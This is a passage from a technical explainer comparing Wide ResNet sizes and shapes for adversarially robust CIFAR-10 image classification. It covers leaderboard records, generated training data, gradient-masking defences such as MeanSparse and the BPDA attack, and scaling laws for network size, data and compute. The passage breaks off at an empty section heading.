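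WRN-34-20 is a harder comparison for WRN-70-16, with 184 million parameters against 267 million. Three experiments on CIFAR-10 alone include both networks. All robust accuracies below are measured with AutoAttack and MultiTargeted combined, so the 2020 gap is 0.32 points rather than the 0.34 measured with AutoAttack alone.

| Experiment | WRN-34-20, clean | WRN-34-20, robust | WRN-70-16, clean | WRN-70-16, robust | Robust lead of WRN-70-16 |
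|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | 85.64% | 56.82% | 85.29% | 57.14% | 0.32 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, ordinary cropping | 85.80% | 55.69% | 86.02% | 57.17% | 1.48 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, CutMix | 87.80% | 59.25% | 87.25% | 60.07% | 0.82 |

WRN-70-16 beats WRN-34-20 in all three comparisons, but it is also larger. On CIFAR-10 alone, the largest network in the grid beat the smallest by about 0.86 points per doubling of parameters. WRN-70-16 is about half a doubling larger than WRN-34-20, so size alone should give it a lead of nearly half a point. That would account for the whole lead in the 2020 result, but about 1.0 and 0.4 points of the other two leads would remain, which could be due to shape.

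The part of the lead that size doesn't explain is hard to distinguish from chance in both experiments. Rebuffi and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 ten times with each method and found a spread of 0.39 points with ordinary cropping and 0.24 with CutMix. Under the same assumptions as for the matched pair, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.55 points with cropping and 0.34 with CutMix. The unexplained lead is therefore less than two standard deviations with cropping and about one with CutMix. In the CutMix experiment, WRN-34-20 also had the higher clean accuracy, by 0.55 points, so the networks may differ partly in how they balance clean and robust accuracy.

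The gap widened between the first two experiments because WRN-34-20 fell by 1.13 points while WRN-70-16 scored almost the same. That fall is larger than the 0.96-point lead that Gowal and colleagues had reported for the deeper network in their matched pair. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the differences from the 2020 results to their longer training, which they say usually helped, but WRN-34-20's score went down. One possible cause is their slower weight average, with $\tau = 0.999$. In a separate test on WRN-28-10 with ordinary cropping, $\tau = 0.9925$ worked best, because a slower average includes more of the weights damaged by robust overfitting. But WRN-70-16 didn't fall similarly, so either the wider network is more sensitive to these settings or one of its two results was unlucky.

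### The missing comparison with WRN-46-20

WRN-46-20 would be a fairer comparison because it is nearly the same size as WRN-70-16, but Gowal and colleagues reported results for it only with the plain training used in the grid. Rebuffi and colleagues left it out of their comparison of network sizes, and it isn't on the RobustBench leaderboard as of April 2026.

An indirect comparison is possible, because both networks have been compared with WRN-28-10. The table gives their leads over it in points.

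| Data | WRN-46-20, plain training | WRN-70-16, improved recipes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 2.44 | 2.73 with ordinary cropping, 2.57 with CutMix |
| Extra data | 2.73 | 3.11 in 2020; in 2021, 2.83 with ordinary cropping and 4.50 with CutMix |

Apart from the last figure, 4.50, WRN-70-16's lead is larger by only 0.1 to 0.4 points. The 4.50 is a poor guide to the effect of shape because it partly reflects the trouble that the small WRN-28-10 had with CutMix and extra images together. Extending the trend fitted to the grid in the previous section from 46 to 70 layers would put WRN-70-16 ahead of WRN-46-20 by about 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 alone and 0.3 with extra data. The indirect figures also favor WRN-70-16, but each combines the results of four networks, which adds noise of around half a point. They are also valid only if a better recipe helps every large network equally. If WRN-46-20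 would have gained slightly more from the recipe than WRN-70-16 did, it could have set the 2020 records.

### The leaderboard since 2020

The table tracks the best robust accuracy on RobustBench, starting with the two records that Gowal and colleagues broke. It uses the "best known" figures, so some are a few hundredths of a point below the AutoAttack scores. The dates are those of the papers, and the maintainers may have added the models at other times. Parameter counts come from the formula, which does not cover RaWideResNet-70-16, a modified design with the same nominal depth and width.

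| Date | Network | Parameters | Images added to CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | WRN-28-10 | 36M | 500,000 real | 59.53% |
| 2020 | WRN-34-20 | 184M | none | 53.74% |
| October 2020 | WRN-70-16 | 267M | none | 57.14% |
| October 2020 | WRN-70-16 | 267M | 500,000 real | 65.87% |
| March 2021 | WRN-70-16 | 267M | 1 million generated | 64.20% |
| March 2021 | WRN-106-16 | 415M | 1 million generated | 64.58% |
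| March 2021 | WRN-70-16 | 267M | 500,000 real | 66.56% |
| 2021 | WRN-70-16 | 267M | 100 million generated | 66.10% |
| 2023 | WRN-70-16 | 267M | 50 million generated | 70.69% |
| 2023 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | – | 50 million generated | 71.07% |
| 2024 | WRN-94-16 | 366M | 300 million generated | 73.71% |

Between October 2020 and 2023, the record rose by 4.82 points while the network stayed the same, so better data and training account for all of that rise. WRN-94-16 was a larger network, with a shape that came from a scaling study, and it was also trained on six times as many generated images, so the effects of these two changes can't be separated using the leaderboard.

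In April 2026, WRN-94-16 still led. A modified version of it came second, and WRN-82-8, a deep and fairly narrow network with only 79 million parameters, came third. WRN-70-16, its modified versions and combinations of networks that include it took the next five places, and eleven of the top twenty. None of the entries is from after 2024. *VanillaBench* counted the same number of robust CIFAR-10 models, 98, in July 2026.

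Lower on the leaderboard, results for the same network vary widely with training. Seven WRN-34-20 entries list no extra or generated images, and their robust accuracies range from 53.42% to 58.09%. That 4.67-point range is more than three times the largest gap between WRN-34-20 and WRN-70-16 in the experiments above. A WRN-34-10 from 2022, with about a sixth as many parameters as WRN-70-16, reached 58.04% without added images. This is higher than the 57.14% of the 2020 WRN-70-16 but lower than the 60.07% that WRN-70-16 reached with CutMix.

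### Why MeanSparse ranks second

The second-ranked network, which has the highest AutoAttack score, is the leading WRN-94-16 with an extra operation inserted after training. *MeanSparse* (2024) introduced this operation, which removes small deviations from each internal feature's mean value and leaves larger ones. The idea is that an attacker relies on many small deviations, while the network can classify ordinary images well without them. Accuracy on unaltered images falls only slightly, from 93.68% to 93.60%.

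However, removing small deviations also hides information from the attack. Within the range that the operation flattens, changing a feature slightly has no effect on the output, so the gradient through that feature is zero. PGD and similar attacks then have no gradient to follow for that feature, even if a larger change in the same direction would fool the network.

An attacker can get around this with a backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack uses the real network to get the prediction but replaces the flat operation with a smooth one to compute the gradient. The resulting direction is only approximately right, but often good enough. RobustBench lists results from AutoAttack's two versions of PGD combined with BPDA for three MeanSparse networks, one of them on CIFAR-100, a similar image dataset with 100 classes.

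| Original network | Dataset | Original, best known | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-94-16 | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, MeanSparse appears to help under standard AutoAttack, but the modified network is less robust than the original under an attack that accounts for the operation. The ranking therefore depends on which accuracy column a reader uses. *VanillaBench* orders models by AutoAttack accuracy and ranks the MeanSparse network first. The RobustBench maintainers rank by best known accuracy, and they invite model-specific attacks because new defences might otherwise adapt to AutoAttack.

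Another entry shows the same problem on a larger scale. It adds a block based on differential equations to the WRN-70-16 that Rebuffi and colleagues trained with extra real images. It scores 71.28% under AutoAttack alone, but adding adversarial images made for the original network lowers its score to 64.20%, below the original's 66.56%.

### Why one shape spread

WRN-70-16 also seems to be popular partly because trained copies are easy to get and modify. Gowal and colleagues released their trained models, and so did Rebuffi and colleagues. Croce and colleagues describe a software library that gives access to more than 80 robust models through a common interface. Anyone with an idea for improving a finished network could download a WRN-70-16 near the top of the leaderboard and modify it without doing the adversarial training themselves. Two of the top eight entries, for example, combine a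 robust WRN-70-16 with a more accurate but less robust ResNet-152.

For researchers who did train their own networks, keeping the same depth and width made results easier to interpret. Rebuffi and colleagues copied the architecture of the 2020 paper closely, so that a higher score for WRN-70-16 could be credited to CutMix or to new training images. The same reasoning had kept WRN-34-10 in use before 2020. Gowal and colleagues had also used WRN-70-16, with the same settings, to set records on CIFAR-100, where robust accuracy rose from 28.42% to 36.88% with extra data, and on CIFAR-10 with a limit on the overall size of the change to an image instead of the change to each colour value.

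Testing other shapes took a lot of computation. WRN-70-16 needs about seven times as much computation per image as WRN-28-10, and even the 2020 grid of smaller networks had required about 48 training runs. Rebuffi and colleagues said they did not report confidence intervals because adversarial training takes so much computation. A group with a new training method had little reason to search for a better network when an established one was available.

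As a result, the many WRN-70-16 entries on the leaderboard are weak evidence that its proportions are good. Most come from researchers who adopted the network to test something else, and very few competing networks of similar size had a different shape. The design is so closely tied to robustness research that *VanillaBench*, which compares robust networks with normally trained ones, had no published clean accuracy for a normally trained WRN-70-16 and used the figure for WRN-40-8 instead.

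## How much was the larger network worth once generated images were added?

With generated images added, WRN-70-16 still led WRN-28-10, which has about a seventh as many parameters, by about three points of robust accuracy. In 2021 the DeepMind group used images from a generative model trained only on CIFAR-10 to replace the 500,000 extra images behind the 2020 record. Those had come from 80 Million Tiny Images, which its creators have since withdrawn because it contained offensive pictures. Compared with training on CIFAR-10 alone, adding the generated images raised robust accuracy by six to nine points for both small and large networks.

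### How generated images enter training

The method in Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, has three steps. They first train a generative model and an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Next, they draw new images from the generative model and label them with the classifier, which is 95.68% accurate on the test set. Finally, they train the robust network on both sets of images:

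$$\min_\theta \;\; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{real}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{generated}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, g(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $g(x)$ is the label from the ordinary classifier and $\alpha$ is the share of real images. Rebuffi and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.3$ and batches of 1,024, so each batch held about 307 real images and 717 generated ones. At a fixed batch size, generated images don't increase the computation per training step, because they replace real ones. But Rebuffi and colleagues used batches of only 512 when training without added images, so adding generated images doubled the number of images processed per step.

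The best results came from a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures and makes a new one by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. The DeepMind group drew a million images from an early diffusion model called DDPM. These images raised WRN-28-10 from 54.44% to 60.73%. A million images from StyleGAN2, an older kind of generator, raised it to 58.17%, and a million from BigGAN, another older generator, raised it to only 55.99%.

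To see why, Gowal and colleagues took 10,000 images from each generator and found the most similar image to each one. The closest match to a DDPM image was a CIFAR-10 training image 29% of the time, a test image 29%, and another DDPM image 42%. The closest match to a BigGAN image was another BigGAN image 70% of the time, which suggests that BigGAN's images are too similar to each other or too different from real ones.

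### Why more images might favour a larger network

In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) measured how much generated images reduce robust overfitting. They trained WRN-28-10 with different numbers of images from a newer diffusion model, each time for the equivalent of 400 passes through CIFAR-10.

| Generated images | Robust accuracy at the best point | At the end of training | Change |
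|---|---|---|---|
| none | 54.37% | 45.29% | −9.08 |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% | −5.43 |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% | +0.01 |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% | +0.15 |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% | −0.02 |

Overfitting disappeared at 500,000 generated images. Using a hundred times as many added only 1.77 points, and Wang and colleagues concluded that WRN-28-10 lacked the capacity to use them all. If they are right, a larger network's lead over WRN-28-10 should grow with the dataset.

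Training length, as well as capacity, limited the small network. With 20 million generated images and larger batches, extending training from 400 to 2,400 passes raised its result from 63.69% to 67.31%. Without generated images, extending training from 400 to 800 passes lowered its best result from 54.57% to 53.13%. Generated images help partly by allowing the network to benefit from longer training.

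### The lead of WRN-70-16

The DeepMind group trained both WRN-28-10 and WRN-70-16 in five settings with added images. The results with 100 million images come from Gowal and colleagues' 2021 paper, and the rest come from Rebuffi and colleagues.

| Added images | Augmentation | WRN-28-10 | WRN-70-16 | Lead of WRN-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 real | ordinary cropping | 63.05% | 65.88% | 2.83 |
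| 500,000 real | CutMix | 62.06% | 66.56% | 4.50 |
| 1 million generated | ordinary cropping | 60.73% | 63.58% | 2.85 |
| 1 million generated | CutMix | 60.73% | 64.20% | 3.47 |
| 100 million generated | ordinary cropping | 63.38% | 66.10% | 2.72 |

With ordinary cropping, the larger network's lead was between 2.72 and 2.85 points, almost the same as the 2.73 points without added images. WRN-70-16 has 7.3 times as many parameters as the smaller network, or 2.9 doublings, so each doubling added slightly less than a point, close to the average across the 2020 grid. The larger network also had higher clean accuracy in all five settings, by 1.0 to 2.3 points, so it did not gain robustness by giving up clean accuracy.

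Going from 1 million to 100 million generated images, with longer training, improved WRN-28-10 by 2.65 points and WRN-70-16 by 2.52. These results don't support the idea that a larger network becomes more valuable with more data.

Gowal and colleagues also trained ResNet-18, a much smaller network, on the 100 million images. It reached 58.50%, up from 50.64% without them, which beat the 57.14% that WRN-70-16 had achieved in 2020 on CIFAR-10 alone. On the same hardware, a standard training run takes 22 minutes for ResNet-18 and six hours for WRN-70-16. When both networks used the generated images, WRN-70-16 was still ahead, and its lead grew from 6.50 points to 7.60.

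The three-point lead is also specific to this test, which limits the change to each colour value. When the limit was on the overall size of the change instead, WRN-70-16 led WRN-28-10 by only 0.94 points with a million generated images, and by 1.69 points when CutMix was also used.

### Why CutMix widened the lead

CutMix accounts for the two largest leads in the table. Its effect on each network depended on the added images.

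| Added images | Effect of CutMix on WRN-28-10 | Effect of CutMix on WRN-70-16 |
|---|---|---|
| none | +3.06 | +2.90 |
| 1 million generated | 0.00 | +0.62 |
| 500,000 real | −0.99 | +0.68 |

Without added images, CutMix helped both networks by preventing robust overfitting. The added images already prevent that overfitting, so CutMix mainly adds variety, and Rebuffi and colleagues think WRN-28-10 is too small to make use of it. When each network is trained with its better method, the larger network's lead with real extra images is 3.51 points instead of 4.50.

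Wang and colleagues found something similar. With a million images from their newer diffusion model, CutMix lowered WRN-28-10 from 63.35% to 62.81%. They suspect that the effect of augmentation depends on the implementation. The results on CIFAR-100 fit the capacity explanation less well. With a million generated images, CutMix raised WRN-28-10 by 1.62 points and WRN-70-16 by 1.35. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so CutMix may have prevented some remaining overfitting, but Rebuffi and colleagues did not test this.

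### Can a larger network make up for a poor generator?

Gowal and colleagues gave a theoretical reason why size might matter more when the generated images are poor. When a network has limited capacity, unrealistic training images use up capacity that it needs for realistic ones. Such a network can achieve its best result only if the generated images follow the same distribution as real images.

A network with unlimited capacity can fit the unrealistic images without doing worse on the realistic ones. The generator then needs only some chance of producing every kind of realistic image, but the labels must still be correct. The generator also must not produce images that both fool the labelling classifier and lie within the attack limit of a realistic image. Random sampling rarely produces such images.

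This helps explain why even very crude images can be useful. Gowal and colleagues fitted a simple Gaussian distribution to the pixels of each class and drew a million samples, which look like coloured blurs. Making these a fifth of each batch raised WRN-28-10's robust accuracy by 0.93 points, but robust accuracy fell when they made up more than half.

To test the role of capacity directly, the group needed a "true" distribution they could sample without limit, so they treated BigGAN's images as real and the Gaussian blurs as the output of a poor generator. They then tested the networks on 10,000 new BigGAN images. As the share of blurs in training fell, all the networks improved and the differences between them shrank. When 99% of the training images were blurs, WRN-70-16 beat ResNet-18 by 17.37 points. That is more than twice its lead on CIFAR-10, which supports the theory, although no one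 would train on such a mixture in practice.

Poor labels hurt the larger network more than the smaller one. When Gowal and colleagues labelled the million DDPM images with a classifier that was only 74.47% accurate, WRN-28-10 fell to 58.15% and WRN-70-16 to 59.83%, which reduced the larger network's lead from 2.85 points to 1.68.

On ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 4/255, five million generated images raised ResNet-152 from 44.44% to 45.30%, but ResNet-50 only from 42.57% to 42.75%. Both networks have the same number of channels at each stage, so they differ in depth, not width. But ResNet-152 also has more than twice as many parameters, so its larger gain could come from its size rather than its depth.

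### Better diffusion models and comparisons on the same data

If capacity makes up for a poor generator, a better generator should reduce the larger network's lead. Wang and colleagues replaced DDPM with EDM, a 2022 diffusion model whose images match the statistics of real ones more closely. They used a version that generates images of a requested class, so each image already has a label. With a million of these images, WRN-28-10 reached a robust accuracy of 63.35%, compared with 62.45% when the images came from a version that couldn't be given a class and were labelled by a classifier. Generating five million images took about 11 hours on four GPUs.

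Their best results were 70.69% for WRN-70-16 and 67.31% for WRN-28-10. The 3.38-point difference can't be attributed to network size alone, because the larger network trained on 50 million generated images and the smaller one on 20 million. Their detailed results allow three comparisons on equal amounts of data. The table gives the batch size and the length of training, measured in equivalent passes through CIFAR-10.

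| Generated images | WRN-28-10 | Passes, batch size | WRN-70-16 | Passes, batch size | Lead of WRN-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 63.35% | 400, 512 | 65.54% | 400, 512 | 2.19 |
| 5 million | 65.53% | 800, 1,024 | 67.92% | 800, 512 | 2.39 |
| 50 million | 67.17% | 1,600, 2,048 | 70.69% | 2,000, 1,024 | 3.52 |

Only in the first comparison did both networks also have the same training settings. In the third, the larger network had more passes but smaller batches. Tests on WRN-28-10 suggest that these differences have small, opposing effects. Extending training from 1,600 to 2,000 passes added 0.08 points, and doubling the batch size from 1,024 to 2,048 added 0.21.

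The larger network's lead grew by 1.33 points between the first row and the last. Noise is unlikely to explain this unless the larger network varies much more than WRN-28-10, which varied by only 0.12 points over five runs with a million images. The lead also grew on CIFAR-100, from 3.04 points with 1 million images to 3.84 with 50 million. Wang and colleagues' capacity argument predicts this growth, though the longer training may have contributed as much as the extra images.

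The DeepMind results with DDPM showed no such growth, even with 100 million images. One possible reason is that DDPM's images had too little useful variety to fill WRN-70-16's capacity, but no experiment has tested this.

The better image generator barely changed the larger network's lead. Wang and colleagues list two results from Pang and colleagues (2022), who used a million DDPM images with the same batch size and number of passes as the EDM runs. WRN-28-10 scored 61.51% and WRN-70-16 scored 63.74%, a lead of 2.23 points. With EDM images, both networks gained about 1.8 points and the lead was 2.19. Other training details may have differed, but these results show no sign that better images make network size less important.

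Generated images do make a small network much better than older large ones. The WRN-28-10 that reached 67.31% beat every WRN-70-16 in the DeepMind table, including the one trained on extra real images with CutMix. By Wang and colleagues' timings, it needed about 550 GPU-hours, while their best WRN-70-16 needed about 2,650. The larger network therefore used almost five times as much computation to gain another 3.4 points.

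### Results from 2026

Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, trained two networks that differ only in width, WRN-28-4 and WRN-28-10, on a million EDM images for 400 passes. The narrower network reached 58.28% and the wider one 61.60%. By the parameter formula, they have about 5.8 million and 36 million parameters, so the extra width added 3.32 points over 2.6 doublings of the parameter count, or about 1.3 points per doubling.

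This is more per doubling than WRN-70-16 gained over WRN-28-10, but the comparison starts from a much smaller network, which may benefit more from extra capacity. Stalder and colleagues' scores are also lower than they should be, and they report not knowing why. Their WRN-28-10 scores 1.75 points below the one Wang and colleagues trained with the same amount of data, and the gap is 2.91 points with 20 million images.

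The paper's main subject is a preprocessing step that adds random noise to each image and then filters it. With this step, WRN-28-10's lead over WRN-28-4 fell to 1.32 points under both standard AutoAttack and a version adapted to random defences. As with CutMix, the change in method affected how much the larger network helped, and such changes can increase or reduce that benefit.

Network design can also matter more than size. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) compares WRN-70-16 with ViT-B/2, a vision transformer that relates small patches of an image to one another instead of using convolutions. With 50 million EDM images and 2,000 passes, ViT-B/2 had higher robust accuracy (71.31% against 70.69%) and higher clean accuracy (94.35% against 93.25%). Transformers of this standard size have about 86 million parameters, less than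 a third as many as WRN-70-16.

Huang and colleagues then also trained ViT-B/2 to match its internal features to the diffusion model's, which raised its accuracy to 72.03%. The same addition raised the accuracy of a WRN-28-10 trained on 20 million images from 67.31% to 67.86%.

### A measure of size, not depth

WRN-70-16 is both deeper and wider than WRN-28-10, so comparing them measures the value of a larger network but doesn't isolate the value of depth. By the parameter formula, going from 28 to 70 layers multiplies the parameter count by 2.86, and going from width 10 to 16 multiplies it by 2.56. Depth therefore accounts for about 1.5 doublings of the parameter count, and width for about 1.4.

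The split between added depth and added width is so even that we can tell almost nothing from the size of the lead about which helped more. The trend fitted to the 2020 grid with extra data gave 1.3 points per doubling of depth and 0.9 per doubling of width, which predicts a lead of 3.2 points for WRN-70-16. Swapping the two rates, so that width helps more, gives a prediction of 3.1 points.

Rebuffi and colleagues changed only the depth when they trained WRN-106-16, which scored 0.38 points above WRN-70-16, but that network is also larger. Researchers could compare depth with width at a nearly fixed size by training WRN-28-27 or WRN-172-10, which have almost the same number of parameters as WRN-70-16, but no one did so in these studies.

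## Where did the gains from larger networks level off?

Robust accuracy was still rising at the largest Wide ResNets in these studies, but by less and less. According to a formula that researchers fitted to many training runs in 2024, doubling the parameter count adds about 1.2 points at the size of WRN-28-10 and about 0.7 points at the size of WRN-70-16. At the larger size, doubling the number of training images from the 100 million used in the 2023 record run would add more, about 1.2 points.

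### From 70 layers to 106

Rebuffi and colleagues ran the cleanest test of depth beyond WRN-70-16. They trained WRN-106-16 with the same width, million generated images and CutMix recipe, and it scored 64.64% under AutoAttack, against 64.25% for WRN-70-16. Clean accuracy was almost the same (88.50% and 88.54%, respectively). The 36 extra layers increase both the parameter count and the computation per image by 56%, and they raise AutoAttack accuracy by 0.39 points, or 39 test images.

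This gain could be noise, depending on which of the earlier noise estimates for WRN-28-10 we use. It is barely more than one standard deviation of the difference between two runs if we use the spread for CutMix without added images, but more than two if we use Wang and colleagues' smaller spread with a million generated images. The second setting is closer to this one, but both estimates come from a network with less than a tenth as many parameters as WRN-106-16.

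In the 2020 grid, gains had already seemed to slow between 40 and 46 layers. But depth alone doesn't seem to set the limit. Uesato and colleagues gained 1.26 points by going from 70 to 106 layers at width 8, which also added 56% more parameters. The same step at width 16 gained less than a third as much. The two experiments used different data, losses and attacks, but this is what we would expect if extra layers help less as the whole network grows.

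### A formula for network size and data

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured this shrinking benefit systematically in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They looked for a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from network size and the amount of training data.

The experiments used eight Wide ResNets with between 6 and 316 million parameters. Three had width 4 (with 28, 40 and 82 layers), three had width 12 (28, 58 and 82 layers) and two had width 16 (70 and 82 layers). The training images came from seven generators of varying quality, and each training set held between 5 and 100 million images. Each network was trained on each image in its set about once. The rest of the training recipe closely followed that of Wang and colleagues.

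The quality measure was the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A perfect generator would score 0, and the seven generators ranged from 35.54 to 1.65. The law has three terms:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

$L$ is the TRADES loss on test images under a 40-step PGD attack, so it reflects both clean and robust performance. $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. $E'$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinitely many images. Image quality enters through the last two terms:

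$$B' = B\,(1+\text{FID})^{\zeta}, \qquad E' = E\,(1+\text{FID})^{\epsilon}$$

| Symbol | Role | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | scale of the network-size term | 6.69 |
| $\alpha$ | how fast that term shrinks with size | 0.24 |
| $B$ | scale of the data term for perfect images | 9.89 |
| $\beta$ | how fast that term shrinks with data | 0.23 |
| $E$ | remaining loss for perfect images | 0.48 |
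| $\zeta$ | effect of image quality on the data term | −0.28 |
| $\epsilon$ | effect of image quality on the remaining loss | 0.16 |

The exponent $\beta$ is unrelated to the weight $\beta$ in TRADES. Because $\epsilon$ is positive and $\zeta$ is negative, worse images increase the loss that can never be removed and decrease the loss that more images can remove. With the best generator, $E'$ is about 0.56 and $B'$ is about 7.5.

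Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the first five values to runs with the best generator, and the two quality exponents to runs with three other generators. The law then predicted the losses for two generators left out of the fit. They also excluded small networks trained on very large datasets, because these networks did worse than the law implied.

To convert loss into accuracy, they fitted a straight line:

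$$\text{robust accuracy} \approx 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

A fall of 0.01 in the loss therefore corresponds to about 0.75 points of accuracy. The accuracies are measured under the PGD attack and are about one point higher than they would be under AutoAttack, but this matters little when comparing two networks.

### What parameter count alone explains

Bartoldson and colleagues did not apply their law to WRN-106-16, but their rounded coefficients are enough to do so. WRN-70-16 and WRN-106-16 trained on the same images, so the data term and the remaining loss cancel. Going from 267 to 415 million parameters should then add

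$$0.7496 \times 6.69 \times \big[(267\times10^6)^{-0.24} - (415\times10^6)^{-0.24}\big] \approx 0.0048$$

or about half a point. WRN-106-16 gained 0.39 points, so its larger parameter count is enough to explain the gain.

The table applies the same calculation to other pairs of networks and compares the predicted gains, in points, with results from earlier sections. All of these experiments used added images, but their recipes and attacks differ from those used to derive the law.

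| Change | What varied | Gain predicted from size | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16, DeepMind, ordinary cropping | both | 2.9 | 2.72 to 2.85 |
| 28 to 46 layers, average in the 2020 grid | depth | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| WRN-34-8 to WRN-106-8, Uesato and colleagues | depth | 2.1 | 2.95 |
| WRN-70-16 to WRN-106-16, Rebuffi and colleagues | depth | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| Width 10 to 20, average in the 2020 grid | width | 2.0 | 1.78 |
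| WRN-28-4 to WRN-28-10, Stalder and colleagues | width | 4.2 | 3.32 |

A formula that uses only the parameter count matches every result to within a point. Two of the three increases in depth gained more than the formula predicts, and both increases in width gained less, which hints that depth has an advantage. But most of these gaps are no larger than the noise, and the two largest come from unusual experiments. Uesato and colleagues used a different loss and attack, and Stalder and colleagues' scores were unexpectedly low.

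The law can't show whether depth is better than width, because it has no term for a network's shape. It gives the same prediction for WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20. The study also didn't test this directly, since no two of its eight networks have different shapes but nearly the same number of parameters.

### What a training run costs

A larger network is worth its cost only if the same computation would not achieve more in another way. Bartoldson and colleagues measured cost in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. They found that one training step with a ten-step attack and TRADES costs about 27 times as much as one forward pass through the network:

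- 1 forward pass on the unaltered image, which the attack uses as its reference;
- 20 for the attack, because each of the ten steps needs a forward pass and a backward pass of similar cost;
- 2 forward passes to compute the loss on the unaltered and the attacked image;
- 4 for the backward pass that updates the weights, which covers both images.

An ordinary training step costs about 3 forward passes, so adversarial training is about nine times as expensive by this count. For a whole run, the cost is approximately

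$$\text{FLOPs} \approx 7822\,N D$$

The constant is much smaller for language models, about 6, because they typically use each parameter once per word fragment, while a convolution reuses its weights across the image. A forward pass through WRN-70-16 takes about 290 operations per parameter, and 27 times 290 is about 7,800.

### Why WRN-70-16 was too large for its data

At a fixed budget, doubling the size of the network halves the number of images it can train on. The loss is lowest when the two terms are in balance:

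$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B'}{D^{\beta}}$$

Since $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate. The WRN-70-16 that set the 2023 record was far from this balance. It trained for 2,000 passes, or about 100 million images counting repeats. The fitted law gives it a network-size term of about 0.064 and a data term of about 0.109, assuming images of the best generator's quality. A smaller network trained on more images should therefore have done better with the same compute.

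Bartoldson and colleagues tested this with WRN-82-8, which has 79 million parameters, less than a third as many as WRN-70-16. At that size, the same training budget is enough for about 340 million images. WRN-82-8 reached 71.59% robust accuracy, 0.90 points more than WRN-70-16, with nearly the same clean accuracy (93.11% against 93.25%). It also needs less than a third of the computation to classify an image. At this budget, robust accuracy fell as they made the network larger. They also fitted two alternative forms of the law, and WRN-70-16 was too large under both.

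WRN-82-8 is deep and narrow, but its gain of 0.90 points isn't clear evidence that depth helps. The law, which doesn't account for shape, predicts a gain of 0.4 points if every training image counts and about 1.6 points if repeated images don't, and the observed gain lies between the two. The study didn't include WRN-28-15, which has 82 million parameters and would have been a natural comparison.

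Bartoldson and colleagues then trained WRN-94-16, a 366-million-parameter network that leads RobustBench with 73.71% robust accuracy. They trained it on 500 million images, counting repeats, drawn from CIFAR-10 and 300 million distinct generated images. This took about seven times as much computation as training WRN-82-8.

The law predicts that the record-holder, WRN-94-16, gains about 0.35 points over the 2023 WRN-70-16 from its larger size and about 2.5 from its additional training images. The total of 2.9 is close to the observed gain of 3.02 points, so the 24 extra layers seem to have contributed very little.

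Moderate departures from the optimal network size also add fairly little computation. Halving the network and training it on more images to reach the same loss takes only about 10% more. A group that plans to use its classifier many times would benefit from a network smaller than the optimum, because the computation saved in use soon exceeds the extra computation needed for training.

### What more computation achieves with limited data

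Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, came to a more pessimistic conclusion about scale. They trained 320 models on CIFAR-10 using four networks: WRN-28-10, WRN-34-10, WRN-34-20 and WRN-70-16. They also varied the loss, the activation function, the number of attack steps, the length of training and whether training included a million generated images. They divided the runs into 19 ranges of computation, took the best result in each, and fitted

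$$\text{accuracy} = C \times (\text{FLOPs})^{\alpha}$$

with $\alpha = 0.01$. Ten times as much computation multiplies accuracy by $10^{0.01} \approx 1.023$, which raises a score of 60% by only 1.4 points. Electricity use, by contrast, grew almost in proportion to computation. The exponent is rounded to one digit, so the true gain could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.1 points.

Bartoldson and colleagues' law gives a somewhat larger gain. If the network and dataset grow in balance, ten times as much computation removes about 24% of the loss that scaling can remove. For a network at the level of WRN-94-16, that means a gain of about 2.4 points. The difference is probably due mainly to data. Debenedetti and colleagues never used more than a million generated images, so their extra computation went into larger networks, more attack steps and longer training.

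A more basic problem is that they could not reproduce the DeepMind result for WRN-70-16. With the same recipe, they reached only 59.92% instead of 63.58%, and their best model reached 60.14%. They checked their code and settings but could not find the cause. The 3.66-point shortfall is more than nine times the gain from WRN-70-16 to WRN-106-16. They also had no confidence intervals, because repeating the runs would have taken too much computation. One 400-pass run of a large Wide ResNet takes more than 16 days on four Nvidia V100 graphics processors.

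Still, network size mattered more in the study with generated images, while the choice of loss and the use of weight averaging mattered less. Without generated images, results for the same network varied widely with those two choices. Like the scaling law, the analysis used only the parameter count and did not separate depth from width.

### The predicted ceiling near 90%

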